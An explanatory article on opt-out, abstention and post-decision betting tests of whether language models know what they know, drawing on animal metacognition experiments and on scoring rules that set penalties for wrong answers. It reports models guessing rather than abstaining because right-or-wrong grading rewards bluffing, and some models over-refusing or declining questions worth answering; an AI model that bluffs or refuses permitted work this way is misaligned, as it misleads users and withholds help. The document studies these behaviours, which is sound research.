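# Opt-out, abstention and betting tests of whether language models know what they know

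## What declining a question or betting on an answer can show

Opt-out and betting tests measure whether a subject can judge how likely its own answers are to be right. Psychologists call this ability metacognition, which means monitoring one's own thinking and acting on what one finds. In an opt-out task, the subject may decline a question or pass it on. In a post-decision wager, it answers first and then bets on that answer. Psychologists use these tests on people, and also on animals because the tests require no spoken report. Researchers now give them to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. If a language model had this ability, people could use it to find out which of the model's answers to check.

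One trivia question can illustrate the different tests. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) asked several models who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010. The options were Linus Pauling, Michael Sugeno (the correct answer), Kazuo Tanaka and Golden Gate. In the simplest version, the model must pick one of the four. Across a thousand such questions, this gives the forced-answer baseline, which records what the model answers when it cannot abstain and how often it is right. Another version adds a fifth option that lets the model abstain. In a betting version, which Kumaran and colleagues did not run, the model would answer "Sugeno" and then stake either 1 point or 10 on being right. The researchers can also show the model its own answer and ask how sure it is, on a ten-step scale from "No chance" to "Almost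 certain".

GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, got 63.7% of the thousand questions right when it had to answer. When it could decline by choosing the fifth option, it declined 56.6%, got 30.0% right and 13.4% wrong.

### Why a choice as well as a report

A model's stated confidence is hard to trust on its own, though asking for it seems to be the easiest test. Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, explains that language models learn from a sizeable share of everything people have written, including many descriptions of their own doubts, so a model can produce convincing introspection by matching the question to such texts. For example, people write things like "Fairly sure, but check the year" about old prizes, and a model can write the same without consulting any internal signal. Human introspection is also an unreliable standard, since people often invent explanations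 of their own behaviour, according to psychological research cited in *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026).

When a model is scored on its choice to answer or decline, it gains no points by talking fluently about what it knows. Declining helps its score only if it would have gotten the declined questions wrong more often than the others. Ackerman uses a game that removes such talk altogether: the model either answers a question or passes it to a teammate, and doesn't need to rate its confidence.

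Testing choices improves on asking for reports but doesn't fully solve the problem, because "I abstain" is also text, and training can instil habits of declining as easily as habits of talking. Researchers can also score both reports and choices against the facts. A choice adds evidence that the model uses information about its likely errors. A model's output may carry good information of this kind while its behaviour ignores it, and a report alone would never reveal this. The two kinds of evidence also overlap only partly. Kumaran and colleagues found that the grade a model gave its own answer correlated only at about 0.3 to 0.4 with the probability it had assigned to that answer, and that each helped to predict abstention even after they had accounted for the other.

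### Confidence, calibration and sensitivity

Stated confidence is the probability or verbal grade, such as "70%" or "Likely", that a model gives when asked how sure it is. It tends to be coarse. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026) cites a finding that more than 78% of such ratings on a 0–100 scale fell on three round numbers.

Token-probability confidence comes from the probabilities a language model computes for every candidate token (a word or a piece of one) as it produces text one token at a time. If the model gives "2" a probability of 0.70 as the next token after "Answer:", its token-probability confidence in Sugeno is 0.70. For free-text answers, Cacioli averages the log-probability over the answer's tokens, but warns that this average measures fluency and does not claim it is a purely metacognitive signal.

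Either kind of confidence can be judged by its calibration and its sensitivity. Calibration is the match between confidence and the frequency of being right. A model is well calibrated at 80% if 80% of the answers it rates at 80% are right. Sensitivity is how well the ratings, or the choices, separate right answers from wrong ones. Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, imagine a subject who gives 100% to every right answer and 99% to every wrong one. This subject has perfect sensitivity but very poor calibration. Cacioli gives an example of the opposite failing. Model A rates every answer at 90% and is right 90% of the time, so it is perfectly calibrated, but its ratings can't help anyone decide which answers to check. Model B gives 95% when right and 60% when wrong. It is right 80% of the time, so its average confidence of 88% is too high,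 but its ratings still separate its right answers from its wrong ones.

Performance on an opt-out task depends on both sensitivity and calibration. A model with good sensitivity but poor calibration can correctly rank its answers by how likely they are to be right and still start declining at the wrong point.

A common summary of sensitivity is the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer carries higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An area of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. GPT-4o's token probabilities reached 0.90 on the set of questions that Kumaran and colleagues used for calibration. Cacioli's tests of four small models on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, are enough to show that accuracy is a poor stand-in for sensitivity. The least accurate model (Llama-3-8B-Base, 47.8% right) had the highest area, 0.847, and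 the most accurate (Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, 62.7% right) had the lowest, 0.760. Four models are too few to establish a trend, and the rank correlation between accuracy and Cacioli's main measure of how informative the confidence is fell to zero on a second set of questions.

A subject's criterion is the level of confidence at which it switches from declining to answering. A model that declines whenever its confidence is below 0.75 has a criterion of 0.75. Coverage is the share of questions the subject answers. GPT-4o answered 434 of its 1,000 questions, so its coverage was 43.4%.

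### Why an abstention rate does not measure self-knowledge

Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed for experiments on perception, supplies the arithmetic for keeping sensitivity and criterion apart. Let H be the share of questions a model answers among those it would get right, and F the share it answers among those it would get wrong. With z as the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, give the standard estimates:

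$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,\bigl(z(H) + z(F)\bigr)$$

Here d′ is the sensitivity and c is the criterion, now on a scale where zero is neutral and positive values are cautious. Two hypothetical models would each get 600 questions right and 400 wrong if they had to answer all 1,000.

| | Answers among the 600 | Answers among the 400 | Abstention rate | Accuracy when answering | d′ | c |
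|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious model | 300 | 64 | 63.6% | 82.4% | 0.99 | +0.50 |
| Bold model | 504 | 200 | 29.6% | 71.6% | 0.99 | −0.50 |

The cautious model has exactly as much insight into its errors as the other model. It declines twice as often, and is more accurate when it does answer, only because its criterion for answering is stricter. Higher accuracy on answered questions is therefore not proof that a model is abstaining wisely, though people often take it that way.

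Real models can have similar accuracy but make opposite errors. On When2Call, a benchmark that tests whether a model should call an outside tool, Dong and colleagues report balanced accuracies of 0.65 for gemma-2-9b and 0.64 for Phi-3.5-mini. Gemma fails to call the tool in most cases that need it, while Phi calls it most of the time, often unnecessarily. Deciding whether to call a tool has the same structure as deciding whether to answer. Dong and colleagues also shifted the criterion, with no significant change in sensitivity, by training four models to imitate copies of themselves whose internal activity they had pushed towards acting.

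Current commercial models differ even more in how often they decline. In *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026) gave eight of them the same 194 multiple-choice questions from Arctic research, each with an option to abstain. When the right answer was among the options, ChatGPT 5.6 Terra abstained 0.0% of the time and ChatGPT Astra 63.0%. The researchers then replaced the right answer with a wrong one, so that abstaining was the only correct response, and abstention rose by just 5 percentage points on average.

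Gemini 3.8 Flash abstained on 8.4% of the questions and Claude Sonnet 5 on 49.8%, the sharpest contrast in these results, yet over both versions of the test each was right in 30.3% of the answers it gave. Removing the right option raised Gemini's abstention by 3.9 points and Claude's by 2.5, and neither increase was significant after correction for multiple tests. This is weaker evidence than a forced-answer baseline would give, because no expert checked the questions and noticing that every option is wrong is not quite the same skill as noticing one's own ignorance. Astra abstained most, but its abstention also rose most when the right option was removed, and it was the most accurate when it answered, so a high abstention rate does not count against a model.

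### From signal to choice

Behind every test of this kind lies an assumed chain. The model has some internal signal of how likely its answer is to be right, the stakes set a criterion, and the model answers if the signal exceeds the criterion. If a wrong answer costs three points and a right one earns one, for instance, answering pays only when the chance of being right is above 0.75. Kumaran and colleagues write the last step as a probability, because the switch is seldom clean:

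$$P(\text{decline}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(T - C)/\tau}}$$

C is the confidence, T is the criterion, and τ is how gradually the model switches between declining and answering as its confidence changes. For GPT-4o, the estimates were about 0.77 for T and about 0.20 for τ, in a test that set no explicit stakes and only advised the model to play safe. With those values, the model would decline about 73% of the time when its confidence is 0.57, and still about 27% of the time when its confidence is 0.97.

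A rule this soft leaves much of a good signal unused. Based on its totals with and without the fifth option, GPT-4o seems to have given up about 337 right answers to avoid about 229 wrong ones, which gives a d′ of only about 0.26. These counts are rough because the option also changed some of its answers. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose only from 63.7% to 69.1%.

The chain can also fail before the final step, because there is sometimes no usable signal. *How to measure metacognition* (Fleming and Lau, 2014) considers the limiting case of a subject who performs at chance. That subject's right answers are lucky guesses, so introspection could not pick them out. Language models can come close to this on hard questions. Among the models in Ackerman's study that return token probabilities, the area under the curve ranged from 0.5 to 0.75. A model at the bottom of that range might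 act on its confidence and still decline the wrong questions.

A model may also have a signal but keep the same criterion when the stakes change. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, told twelve versions of small open models to answer only if their chance of being right exceeded a stated threshold. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 should have made them decline more questions. In a format that named abstention as a permitted reply, the rate of declining fell by 0.8 percentage points. The models were already declining 93% of the questions in that format, so the rate had little room to rise, but they also declined less as the threshold went up in a format that didn't name abstention as a permitted reply.

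Larger models may do better. Servajean and Servajean warned GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508 that one of two possible answers carried a high risk, and all three shifted away from the risky answer. But the models were choosing which label to give a sentence, so the experiment doesn't show that they can decide when to give no label.

Response habits also affect the results. In Moon's study, an instruction to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91% at the same threshold. Dong and colleagues asked yes-or-no questions about whether to use a tool, then reversed the wording so that "No" meant going ahead. For three Qwen3.5 models and GLM-4-32B, most of the apparent caution was a preference for the word "No". Some models in Ackerman's game had the opposite habit and hardly ever deferred to the teammate, even one with a perfect record.

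Cues in the question are harder to catch, because a model that relies on them can produce the same results as one that knows what it knows. A model may have learned that questions about obscure engineering prizes are difficult, and decline the Rosenblatt question for that reason without checking whether it has the answer. It will then decline a larger share of the questions it would get wrong than of those it would get right, and score well. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) points out that lower confidence ratings on questions that look difficult can likewise make a model more reliable in practice without reflecting any self-knowledge. A tester could distinguish self-knowledge from reliance on cues by using questions that look hard but that the model gets right, such as one about an obscure prize whose winner it knows, and questions that look easy but that it gets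 wrong.

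## Choosing the form of the test

Animal researchers have had trouble with difficulty cues since their first experiment of this kind. In 1995 the psychologist J. David Smith and colleagues tested a bottlenosed dolphin. It heard a tone and had to press one paddle if the tone was exactly 2,100 Hz and another if it was any lower, down to 1,200 Hz. The dolphin made more mistakes as the tones approached 2,100 Hz. The researchers then added a third paddle that let it swap the current tone for an easy one at 1,200 Hz. It seldom pressed this paddle after low tones, but did so more often the closer the tone came to 2,100 Hz. People behaved almost identically in a similar task. Hampton, in *Multiple demonstrations of metacognition in nonhumans* (2009), accepts that the dolphin adapted its choices to its chances of being right, but points out that the hard tones were also the high ones. The dolphin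 could have learned that tones just under 2,100 Hz seldom led to a reward, and pressed the third paddle without any sense of being unsure.

Hampton calls this kind of information public, because an onlooker could use it just as well. If a friend asks whether you could answer his six-year-old's question about psychology, you judge from your general expertise, and the friend would judge about as accurately. But when a colleague asks whether you remember the title of B. F. Skinner's first book, you have to search your memory, which nobody else can do. An opt-out task is meant to test for this private information, so the tester has to prevent public information from producing the same result. Choosing when to offer the option helps to prevent this.

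### Before, alongside or after the answer

The dolphin could choose the third paddle while the other two were also available. *Metacognition in nonhuman primates*, a review, reports that most later studies of primates have also offered the choice to decline during the test itself. The Rosenblatt question with its fifth option has this form too. The weakness of this form is that the subject can make only one response, so declining competes with answering. An animal that isn't strongly inclined towards any answer may decline simply because it hasn't already made another response. Animals also hesitate when they don't know what to do. Hampton has watched monkeys look back and forth between the pictures before choosing, and a monkey could learn to decline whenever it notices itself doing this.

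Hampton (2001), in *Rhesus monkeys know when they remember*, avoided both problems by offering the choice before the test appeared. A monkey studied a picture on a touchscreen and then waited. On two-thirds of the trials it could then take a memory test or decline it, and on the rest it had to take the test. It got a food it liked if it picked the studied picture from among several, nothing if it picked a wrong one, and a guaranteed but less attractive food if it declined. According to Griffin's commentary on the experiment, *Animals know more than we used to think*, the monkeys usually took the test after waiting 15 to 30 seconds and mostly declined it after two to four minutes. Since no test was on the screen when they chose, they could not have been reacting to their own hesitation over the answers. Pigeons had failed when they had to judge before the test appeared.

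Foote and Crystal (2007) adapted the design for rats. Each rat heard a burst of noise and had to classify it as short (2 to 3.62 seconds) or long (4.42 to 8 seconds) (Crystal, 2019, in *Comparative Approaches to Metacognition*). Before the two answer levers came out, the rat poked its nose into one hole to take the test or another to decline. On some trials only the hole for taking the test was open. A right answer earned 6 food pellets, a wrong one none, and declining earned 3. These rewards gave the rats little reason to decline, because guessing between two levers also earns 3 pellets on average. A rat that declines anyway may just prefer a sure meal or a shorter trial.

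In the third form, the subject answers and then bets. *Transfer of Metacognitive Skills and Hint Seeking in Monkeys* (Kornell, Son and Terrace, 2006 working paper, published in a journal in 2007) used this form with rhesus monkeys. The Association for Psychological Science describes the memory version in *Monkeys' Ability to Reflect on their Thoughts May Have Implications for Infants*. A monkey saw six photographs, had to pick out one of them from a larger set, and then touched a high-risk or a low-risk icon. The high-risk icon won 3 tokens if the answer had been right and lost 3 if it had been wrong, while the low-risk icon always won 1. The monkey could later exchange tokens for food. If p is the chance of being right, betting high has the higher average return when 3p − 3(1 − p) > 1, which means p must be above 2/3. A monkey choosing blindly among nine pictures would lose more than 2 tokens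 per high bet on average, so it had a much clearer reason for caution than the rats did. The monkeys tended to bet high after right answers and low after wrong ones.

A bet lets the tester score an answer to every question, because the subject never skips one. However, the subject can base its bet on anything that happened while it was answering, such as a long hesitation. The table applies Hampton's analysis to all three timings.

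| Explanation that needs no self-monitoring | Choice before the test | Choice alongside the answers | Bet after the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The subject has learned which material is hard | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| The subject reacts to its own hesitation over the answers | Ruled out | Possible | Possible |
| Declining wins because no answer has a strong pull | Ruled out | Possible | Ruled out |

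The three forms may also measure somewhat different abilities. Morgan, Kornell and colleagues (2013), in *Retrospective and Prospective Metacognitive Judgments in Rhesus Macaques (Macaca mulatta)*, note that judgements about performance made before a test can differ from those made after it. A subject that chooses during a test can see the possible answers, one of which may look familiar, while a subject that chooses earlier must rely on memory alone. Six monkeys in *Prospective and concurrent metamemory of familiarity and working memory by rhesus monkeys* judged their memory accurately both before and during the test, so success doesn't always depend on seeing the answers.

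### The reward-learning objection

The timing of the choice cannot rule out the explanation in the table's top row. The rats chose before the levers appeared, but they had already heard the noise. They could have learned that noises of about four seconds brought little reward, and declined the test after hearing one. Hampton's monkeys had a similar cue in the length of the wait. Zakrzewski, Perdue and colleagues (2014), in *Cashing Out*, call this the dominant criticism of the field, and add that fixed payoffs may encourage such conditioned responses.

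Researchers have tried hiding the link between a stimulus and its reward, so that monkeys can't simply learn which stimuli to decline. Smith, Beran and others withheld rewards for a while and then gave them out in scrambled order, so a monkey could hardly tell which trial had earned which reward. The monkeys still declined the difficult trials. Betting experiments can use a milder version of this precaution. In a later betting experiment, described in the University of Rochester's *Monkey sees. . . monkey knows?*, the monkey had to bet before it received any reward for its answer.

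Another reply is to change the task. If a monkey has only learned to avoid certain stimuli, the habit should be useless with new ones. Kornell and colleagues' monkeys had learned to bet in perceptual tasks, and they immediately bet sensibly in a new perceptual task and in the memory task. Couchman and colleagues, in *Beyond stimulus cues and reinforcement signals* (2010), gave monkeys and people a series of quite different tasks to remove the cues that could carry over. Reward history can hardly matter in *Spontaneous Metacognition in Rhesus Monkeys*, where each of 120 monkeys made a single decision. A person appeared to hide food in an apparatus of one or two tubes. Monkeys that saw where the food went tended to search there. When something had blocked their view, they tended to peer first into a central spot from which they could check both hiding places. This is good evidence that monkeys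 look for information they lack, though looking for food differs from judging how likely an answer is to be right.

Comparing chosen and forced tests addresses the objection more directly. Suppose a rat declines half of all four-second noises only because they are four seconds long. The ones it accepts should then be no easier for it than the ones it declines, so its accuracy at that length should be the same whether or not it had a choice. If it is more accurate on the tests it chose, it must have used something other than length that varied from trial to trial. Foote and Crystal found that rats were more accurate on chosen tests, and the gap widened as the noises got harder to classify.

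A critique on the forum LessWrong, which shares the original paper's title, *Metacognition in the Rat*, puts the rats' accuracy on the hardest noises at about 75% when they had chosen the test and just under 50% when they had not. That gap looks too large. If forced tests are simply a mixture of tests the rats would have taken and tests they would have declined, their accuracy on the declined ones follows from the coverage k:

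$$A_{\text{declined}} = \frac{A_{\text{forced}} - k\,A_{\text{chosen}}}{1-k}$$

If the rats took half of the hardest tests when they could choose, this comes to (0.50 − 0.375)/0.5, or 25%. Pressing a lever at random would have given 50%, so something besides good choices probably widened the gap. Being unable to decline may have made the rats perform worse, or the numbers may be noisy, since they come from only three rats. According to the critique, five other rats gave no evidence either way. Later work on rats hasn't settled the matter. Templer, Lee and Preston found that nine rats remembered smells better on tests they chose than on forced ones, but they thought learned cues might still explain this and ran three further tests to check. Templer (2019) describes an experiment in which rats could hear a noise again before classifying it, and they were no more likely to replay it when it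 was hard to classify.

A simple model that Smith and others published in 2008 led Crystal to doubt that his rats had shown metacognition. In this model, a stimulus produces an imprecise impression, and the animal gives whichever response is strongest. The strength of "short" is greatest for clearly short noises and falls exponentially as the noise seems longer, while the strength of "long" follows the opposite pattern. Declining has the same modest strength whatever the stimulus, perhaps because it always earns some reward.

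Some illustrative numbers show what follows. Let an impression u run from −1 (clearly short) to +1 (clearly long), and let the strengths be

$$S_{\text{short}} = e^{-2(1+u)}, \qquad S_{\text{long}} = e^{-2(1-u)}, \qquad S_{\text{decline}} = 0.3.$$

Declining wins whenever u is between about −0.4 and +0.4. Suppose a long noise that is hard to classify gives an average impression of 0.2, and an easy one gives an average of 0.8, both varying from trial to trial with a standard deviation of 0.4.

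| | Declined | Accuracy when forced | Accuracy when chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard noise | 62% | 69% | 82% |
| Easy noise | 16% | 98% | 99.8% |

Nothing in the model represents uncertainty, but the simulated animal still declines hard noises more often, and its advantage on chosen tests still grows with difficulty. These two results had seemed to require metacognition. When the animal's impression of a noise happens to fall near the middle, its answers are weak and more likely to be wrong, so declining removes those trials.

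The other replies don't rule out the model either. It doesn't rely on learning which stimuli to avoid, so scrambled rewards don't affect it, and Crystal reports that it can reproduce the behaviour of Hampton's monkeys with new waiting times and on trials when they had seen no picture. Crystal and Foote (2009), in *Metacognition in Animals*, concluded that simple mechanisms were enough to explain the data from existing methods. Smith, Beran and colleagues (2009), in *Animal Metacognition*, disagreed and argued that associative learning explains some of the important results poorly.

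Both sides have a point, because they are partly arguing about different claims. Transfer and the chosen-forced gap are good evidence against learned avoidance of particular stimuli, but much weaker evidence that an animal knows it is unsure, since response strength can produce the same results. A rule based on response strength might be adequate for someone who only wants a language model to decline questions it would get wrong, but it is a problem for a tester who wants to call the result self-knowledge.

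### What changes for a language model

In *Using Tools From Animal Psychology to Measure Metacognition in Artificial Intelligence*, Voudouris, Voudouris and Cheke (2025) gave a version of the animal task to deep reinforcement-learning agents, which learn by trial and error which actions earn reward, and to vision-language models, which take images as well as text. The systems had to learn to tell apart two stimuli that were more similar on some trials than on others, and were rewarded for right answers and punished for wrong ones. The researchers measured how often the systems made no choice and how this varied with the similarity of the stimuli. They found "some limited evidence" that the systems monitored their own uncertainty. The reward-learning objection applies here as it does to the dolphin, because similarity is a visible property of the stimuli and similar pairs bring less reward.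 A system might make fewer choices on similar pairs because it monitors its own uncertainty, or because it has learned that those pairs bring less reward.

Unlike this test, most tests of language models only describe the payoffs. A monkey learns the penalty for a wrong high bet by losing tokens, whereas a language model reads that a wrong answer loses three points, and no points are ever awarded or deducted. If every question starts a new conversation, the model has no reward history within the test, and each choice is a one-off decision like those of the 120 monkeys. This answers the objection only for the test itself, because developers also train their models by rewarding some replies over others, which may have taught a model to decline certain kinds of question. The tester usually can't inspect that training. A model can also easily ignore a described payoff, so the tester has to check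 that the payoff affects its choices. Described payoffs are easy to change, though, because the tester can raise the stakes by rewriting one sentence, and this avoids the unchanging payoffs that Zakrzewski and colleagues worry about.

Training data cause a different difficulty. Hampton requires that the subject get some questions right and others wrong, since otherwise its choices cannot vary with its accuracy. If a model has seen the question set with its answers, it may make too few errors. If it has seen people complain that the questions are hard, it has a public cue that the tester may not know about. The model has probably also read about dolphins and monkeys that declined difficult tests, and could imitate them.

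Animal researchers have more control over what their subjects know. *Metacognition in nonhuman primates* reports that monkeys tended to decline the test when they had been given no picture to remember, and on those trials they certainly didn't know the answer. A tester could do something similar with a language model by putting an invented fact in half the prompts and asking the same question each time. This would cleanly control what the model can find in its prompt, but the tester would learn little about whether the model can judge the knowledge it acquired in training.

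The option to abstain is also a string of text, and the model chooses it in the same way as any other. At temperature 0, the usual setting for repeatable tests, the model picks the token with the highest score. Suppose "abstain" always scores 4. If the model has learned the answer to a question, the right letter might score 6 and the others 2, so it answers. If it hasn't, all four letters might score about 3, so it abstains. This is the flat-strength model again, with letters in place of levers. Moon's instruction to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" could have increased abstention just by raising the score of one string.

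Offering the opt-out at a different time from the answers removes this direct competition. The tester could show the Rosenblatt question without its options, ask whether the model wants to take it, and only then reveal the four names. The model would first choose between "take it" and "decline", neither of which is an answer to the question. The Delegate Game in *How Self-Aware Are LLMs?* instead puts the letter for passing a question to a teammate beside the answer letters.

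An early choice gives less protection with a language model than with a monkey. Once the question is in the prompt, the model may work out an answer internally before it says whether it will take the test. Many current models also write out their reasoning first. If that text includes "it could be Tanaka, or perhaps Sugeno", the model can read its own hesitation and decline because of it, much as a monkey might notice itself looking back and forth. To exclude this, a tester has to switch off or limit the written reasoning. If the choice comes after the answer, the model can also read what it wrote, and may judge its plausibility as it would judge someone else's answer.

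One advantage of a language model is that testers can repeat a question, because the model's weights don't change between conversations. A monkey remembers a test it has taken, so experimenters have to compare average accuracy on different trials. With a model, the tester can ask the identical question once with the option to decline and once without. The tester can then look up each declined question in the forced-answer baseline, rather than infer accuracy on those questions from averages, as with the rats. If the model's output has some randomness, repeated runs also show how often it gets a given question right. If it answers correctly in 14 of 20 forced runs, its chance on that question is about 70%, and the tester can see whether it declines such questions less often than ones it gets right in 5 of 20.

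The comparison isn't perfect, because adding an option changes the prompt and can change the answer, as it sometimes did for GPT-4o. Running one question a thousand times gives a precise result only for that question, and a model that handles it well may have learned something specific to that question. The tester still needs many different questions to find out whether the model can judge its own answers.

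## Setting the payoffs and checking that the model responds to them

The tester first has to decide how many points a right answer, a wrong answer and an abstention will earn. Most tests of language models award one point for a right answer and none for anything else. A model scores best under that scheme by never abstaining, so a test of abstention needs different payoffs.

### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

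Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that if only right answers earn points, abstaining never has the highest expected score, whatever the model believes about the answer. For example, if a right answer earns one point, an answer with a 5% chance of being right earns 0.05 points on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. Kalai and colleagues compare language models to students who bluff in exams because a blank scores no better than a mistake.

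Kalai and colleagues also looked at ten popular benchmarks. Nine grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". In the tenth, WildBench, a language model grades replies on a ten-point scale, but "I don't know" may still score lower than a reply with invented facts. Developers rely partly on such scores to tune and choose models, so Kalai and colleagues argue that this grading is part of the reason models continue to guess when they don't know the answer.

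*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the work, gives an example from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost all of them and got more than three-quarters wrong. Its accuracy was still slightly higher than that of GPT-5-mini, which made far fewer errors because it often abstained.

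The proof shows that guessing raises a model's score, but it would take experiments on training to find out how much of a model's habit of guessing comes from benchmarks. The proof is still a reason for testers to state the payoffs in the prompt, which Kalai and colleagues call an open rubric. A model that answers every question in a quiz with no stated payoffs may be following the usual rules of quizzes, so its low abstention rate is poor evidence that it misjudges what it knows.

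### The break-even probability

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses λ points and abstaining earns 0. If p is the model's chance of being right, answering earns on average

$$p - \lambda(1-p).$$

This is above zero when p(1 + λ) > λ, so answering pays when

$$p > t = \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}.$$

A penalty of 1 gives a break-even probability of 0.5, a penalty of 3 gives 0.75, and a penalty of 9 gives 0.9. The penalty for a chosen threshold t is λ = t/(1 − t). The 2025 preprint pairs a threshold of 0.75 with a penalty of 2, but this seems to be a misprint, because its own formula gives 3. A tester who copied the number would give the model contradictory instructions, because a penalty of 2 makes answering worthwhile above a probability of 0.67.

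In a hypothetical test of 100 questions, the model has a 90% chance of being right on each of 40 questions, 60% on another 40 and 30% on the last 20. The table gives the average result for four policies.

| Policy | Right | Wrong | Score at λ = 1 | Score at λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstain on everything | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Answer the 40 questions at 90% | 36 | 4 | +32 | +24 |
| Answer the 80 questions at 60% or more | 60 | 20 | +40 | 0 |
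| Answer everything | 66 | 34 | +32 | −36 |

At λ = 3, the model's chance of being right is above the break-even probability of 0.75 only on the 40 easiest questions, and answering just those gives the best score, +24. Answering every question scores −36. At λ = 1, the break-even probability falls to 0.5, so the model should also answer the 40 questions it has a 60% chance of getting right, which brings its score to +40.

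The always-abstain score is 0 in both columns. Whether a model beats it depends on its accuracy on the questions it answers. If k is the coverage and A is that accuracy, the average score per question is

$$U = k\,\bigl(A - \lambda(1-A)\bigr) = k\,\frac{A - t}{1 - t}.$$

So a model scores above zero only if A is greater than t. This is a weak test, because gains from good answers can offset losses from bad ones. At λ = 3, answering 80 questions gives an accuracy of exactly 75% and ties with abstaining on everything, even though half of the answers lose 0.6 points each on average. A tester should therefore also compare the model with the best available policy, using repeated forced-answer runs to estimate the model's chance of answering each question correctly.

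Those estimates also help in choosing the penalties. In the example, the best policy changes only when λ passes about 0.43, 1.5 or 9, the break-even penalties for 30%, 60% and 90% chances of a correct answer, so raising λ from 2 to 8 should change nothing. If a tester used only those two penalties and the model abstained equally often under both, that would be no evidence that it ignored them. The penalties need to be far enough apart that many questions fall between their break-even probabilities.

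Multiple-choice questions make the penalty harder to set because a model can guess correctly. Suppose it has a 60% chance of recalling an answer, and otherwise picks at random from four options. It will be right 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.25, or 70%, of the time. With a penalty of 2, it should abstain if it has to write its own answer, but answer if it can see the options. A blind guess among four options breaks even at λ = 1/3, so a smaller penalty gives a model no reason to abstain. With two options, a blind guess breaks even at λ = 1, so even a one-point penalty gives it no reason to abstain on a yes-or-no question.

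### The same rule with a reward for abstaining

In their 2026 version, Kalai and colleagues state the rule differently. A right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one earns 0, and abstaining earns t. If the model has probability p of being right, answering earns p on average, so it should answer when p is greater than t. The model needs no formula to find this threshold because it equals the score for abstaining. If abstaining earns 0.75 points, the model should answer when it is more than 75% likely to be right.

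This is the penalty rule on another scale. If U is a score on the penalty scale, the score on the reward scale is

$$R = t + (1-t)\,U.$$

A right answer (U = 1) becomes 1, an abstention (U = 0) becomes t, and a wrong answer (U = −t/(1 − t)) becomes 0. The policies from the example rank in the same order on both scales.

| Policy, for 100 questions | Penalty scale, λ = 3 | Reward scale, t = 0.75 |
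|---|---|---|
| Abstain on everything | 0 | 75 |
| Answer the 40 questions at 90% | +24 | 81 |
| Answer the 80 questions at 60% or more | 0 | 75 |
| Answer everything | −36 | 66 |

Results on the reward scale are easier to misread. A score of 66 out of 100 can look respectable even when the model would have scored 75 by declining every question. Differences also shrink as t rises. At t = 0.75, the best policy's 24-point lead over abstaining on the penalty scale becomes 6 points on the reward scale, and at t = 0.9 any lead is a tenth of its size on the penalty scale. Reporting the always-abstain score beside every result avoids both problems.

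A model may respond differently to the two scales even though they are equivalent. Moon cites I-CALM, a 2026 study by Zong and colleagues, which found that models' choices depended much more on the reward for abstaining than on the penalty for errors. Moon takes this to mean that the presence of a reward for abstaining matters more than its size. Kalai and colleagues mostly used the reward wording, but a small check with penalties suggested similar performance.

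### Whether models follow stated payoffs

Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025), in *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?*, tested six models from 2024, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. They used four-option questions from medical licensing exams (MedQA), from 57 school and university subjects (MMLU) and from graduate-level science (GPQA). In the high-risk settings, a right answer earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 4 or 8. In the low-risk settings, a right answer earned 4 or 8 points and a wrong one lost 1. If a right answer earns *a* points and a wrong one loses *b*, the break-even probability is *b*/(*a* + *b*), which is 0.80 or 0.89 in the high-risk settings and 0.20 or 0.11 in the low-risk ones. A blind guess is right 25% of the time, so a model should never refuse in the low-risk settings.

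The researchers compared a plain prompt with one that stated the payoffs, allowed refusal and told the model to score as high as possible. They divided each total by the maximum possible score, so a perfect result was 1 and refusing every question scored 0. Stating the payoffs helped very little. On GPQA with the 8-point penalty, the average score rose from −3.66 to −3.47, and in the low-risk settings the averages fell slightly.

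These scores could be poor because the models misjudge their chances or because they don't weigh the payoffs. One extreme setting distinguishes the two because it made refusing the best choice however confident the model was: a right answer earned nothing and a wrong one lost a point. The models refused only 6% to 42% of the GPQA questions. But when the researchers replaced the questions with a gamble among four choices with the same payoffs, the models refused 93% to 99% of the time. They could reason about the payoffs alone, but mostly failed to do so while also answering a difficult question.

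Splitting the decision across three prompts raised scores. The model answered the question in the first, estimated its confidence in that answer in the second, and used the confidence and the payoffs to decide whether to answer in the third. On GPQA with the 8-point penalty, the average score rose from −3.47 to −1.31, and GPT-4o's rose from −3.21 to −0.05. Two reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering, also improved: o3-mini went from −1.74 to −0.52 and DeepSeek-R1 from −1.41 to −0.23. Asking for all the steps in a single reply gave no consistent improvement.

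Wu and colleagues found that the separate prompts made models much more likely to calculate an expected value. In one reply that skipped the calculation, the model refused to answer at 95% confidence because the 8-point penalty looked so large, although answering had an expected value of 0.95 − 0.05 × 8, or +0.55 points. When the confidence step included the model's reasoning along with the chosen letter, the confidence was less well calibrated and the final score was usually worse.

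The gain from splitting shows what models can do with help, but it is weaker evidence about what they do unprompted, because the last prompt gives them a confidence figure and leaves them little to do but arithmetic. Even with this help, the average score at the 8-point penalty was below zero on GPQA and MedQA and barely above zero on MMLU (0.012). In the low-risk settings, splitting lowered the average scores, apparently because the models refused questions that were worth guessing on.

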